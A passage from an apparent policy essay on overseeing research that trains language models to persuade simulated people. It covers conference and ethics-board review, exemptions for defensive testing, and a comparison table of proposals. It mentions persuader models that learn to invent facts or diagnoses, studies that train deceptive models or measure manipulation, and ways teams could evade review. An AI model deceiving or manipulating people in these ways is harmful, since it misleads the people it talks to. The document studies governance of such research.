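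Simulated studies are also much easier to hide than clinical trials, which involve patients, doctors and months of records. A team with an open model can run a thousand simulated studies in private, choose the best and register it as if it were the first. Journals could refuse to publish unregistered studies, but they couldn't detect studies registered this way, and their refusal wouldn't affect a company, such as a bank, that doesn't need to publish.

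Conferences can also set ethical conditions for accepting a paper. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers in 2021 only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of ICLR, another large AI conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Before accepting an influence study, a conference could require the team to remove a model trained to persuade from its public files, or to test the model for deception.

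Conference reviewers see finished work, so they have better evidence than a funding panel about what the persuader learned. But they can only keep the paper out of the conference, and the model may already be online. Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and many of them know more about machine learning than about fraud.

### Who has time to review

All these checks need reviewers, and ethics boards are already busy. Kolstoe (2021), in *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, argues that these boards should not be mainly responsible for judging later uses. Predicting how others will apply a result is so difficult that a board trying to do it for every project might never reach a decision, and would have less time to protect participants. Kolstoe thinks funders, professional bodies and institutions should decide earlier which kinds of research ought to go ahead. A board that notices a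 danger can still question the researchers, refuse to support the study if their answer is poor, and ask the institution for a clearer policy.

Kolstoe's argument against sending every simulated study to an ethics board is a good one, but it depends on somebody having considered the problem earlier. Governments have signed treaties on chemical weapons, but usually nobody has decided anything beforehand about persuaders trained on simulated people, and a study with invented personas may never reach the board that is supposed to notice what others missed. The argument therefore supports review by funders more than it supports the status quo.

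Stanford's experience suggests that the burden of review can be modest. The panel required no further response for 25 of the 35 small grants. Bernstein told Stanford University's *Q&A* that he had expected researchers to complain about red tape, and was surprised that every survey respondent would submit to the review again. But 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel said they would submit again only if they had to. The Stanford team accepts that extra review takes time and expertise, and suggests that a large funder add one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of creating a separate process.

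### Delay to defensive research

A rule that covers every attempt to persuade simulated people would also cover many safety tests. *CogManip* (2026) measures how language models manipulate people over several turns of conversation, using emotional coercion and exploiting psychological weaknesses. Its developers had a language model play the user so that their large-scale tests would not manipulate anyone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which a model tries to change the opinion of a voter, who may be a person or another model. If review took two months each time, developers might release new models before anyone had tested them for manipulation, or test them less often.

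An exemption for defensive research would be easy to abuse, since almost any team can describe its purpose as protective. Shen and colleagues described their study of hidden influence that way with good reason, but a team planning to sell a persuader could do the same. An exemption based on what the team produces would be harder to abuse. A team that only tests an existing model could proceed without review, while a team that trains a new persuader would answer a few questions first and would need a fuller review to release it. *CogManip* could start without review. Wei and colleagues, who trained deceptive prosecutors in order to study them, could start after a short check and would face serious questions only about what to release.

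A deadline for reviewers would also help. For example, a defensive project could begin if the reviewers raised no objection within two weeks. This would put pressure on the reviewers instead of the researchers, but applying the same rule to a persuader about to go on sale would be risky.

### Moving the work to companies

Strict rules at universities could push influence research into companies, where outsiders would learn less about it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, put their study software in a public repository, so anyone can copy the method, but outsiders cannot see the full records of what the team's industry partners learned. If a university team gave up on the savings chatbot because of the paperwork, a bank might take over the work and publish nothing.

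This is a reason to keep university review light, but not to abandon it. Universities train many of the people who do this work and publish methods that companies use. They can also attach conditions to partnerships. If the bank wanted the university's help, the contract could require it to have the chatbot independently checked before launch and to report any losses among the first customers.

For companies that work alone, the product rather than the research would have to trigger oversight. Consumer and AI laws already work this way, but they mostly punish harm after it happens. A regulator could require banks to keep records of their simulated tests and hand them over on request. Banks are a fairly easy case because they already need a licence. Political consultancies usually do not, and in the United States, requiring them by law to submit their messages for approval would probably violate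 the First Amendment.

### Telling health messages from manipulation

Reviewers may not be able to tell before training which projects will produce something harmful. For example, a hospital might train a chatbot to persuade people to stop smoking, using the same method as the savings team. Both chatbots would practise on simulated people and receive a reward when the listener agrees. The hospital has a better aim, but its chatbot might learn to make up smokers' test results. The savings chatbot might learn to explain the fund's charges clearly because simulated pensioners trust it more when it does.

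Even a skilled panel would make many mistakes if harmful projects were rare. Suppose it reviews 500 projects, of which ten would lead to a harmful technique. It correctly flags eight of the ten, but also flags 10% of the other 490:

flagged projects = 8 + 49 = 57

In this invented example, only about one in seven of the 57 flagged projects is harmful. Stopping them all would block about six useful or harmless projects for every harmful one. If the panel instead asked those teams only for a sample of conversations after training, each wrongly flagged team would lose perhaps a few days. An early check should therefore lead to further questions more often than to a refusal.

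Before training, reviewers can check whether the reward penalises false statements, whether the simulated audience includes people with dementia, and who intends to use the result. After training, they can also check the tactics the model uses. The hospital's chatbot should fail review if it invents a diagnosis, even though lying might prevent some deaths from lung cancer. A true but frightening description of lung cancer is harder to judge, because philosophers disagree about whether appeals to fear are manipulative. In such cases, reviewers might reasonably give the hospital more freedom than the bank, since the smoker stands to benefit from being persuaded and the pensioner may not.

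The table compares the main proposals. "Not stated" marks a question that a proposal leaves open. The entries for transfer review, release limits and registration are partly inferred from similar systems in other fields.

| Proposal | Origin | What triggers it | Who reviews | What they can stop | Who pays | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's four questions | Made for simulation | Simulating people with a language model | The institution | Not stated | Not stated | Call the work software testing |
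| Bonagiri and colleagues' scheme | Made for simulation | High-risk modelling of particular people | Independent reviewers, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Use invented personas |
| Luo and colleagues' conditions | Made for simulation | Using a simulation to inform policy | Independent validators and the people simulated | Use of the results in policy | Not stated | Keep the simulation off the record |
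| Training audits, as Cheng and colleagues suggest | Made for simulation | Training a model to persuade | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Skip the audit, which is voluntary |
| Ethics and Society Review | Borrowed | A grant application | A faculty panel, but the funder decides | The grant | The university and a foundation | Use other money |
| Transfer review | Borrowed | First use on real people | An ethics board or a regulator | The test or launch | Whoever launches the product | Publish the technique for others to use |
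| Release limits | Borrowed | Releasing a persuader or simulator | Usually the developer | Free access to the model | The developer | Rebuild the model from the paper |
| Registration | Borrowed | Starting a study | Nobody judges the study | Publication, if journals insist | Funders or journals | Run the study first and register later |
| Publication review | Borrowed | Submitting a paper | Conference or journal reviewers | Acceptance of the paper | Mostly volunteers, with their time | Post the work online |
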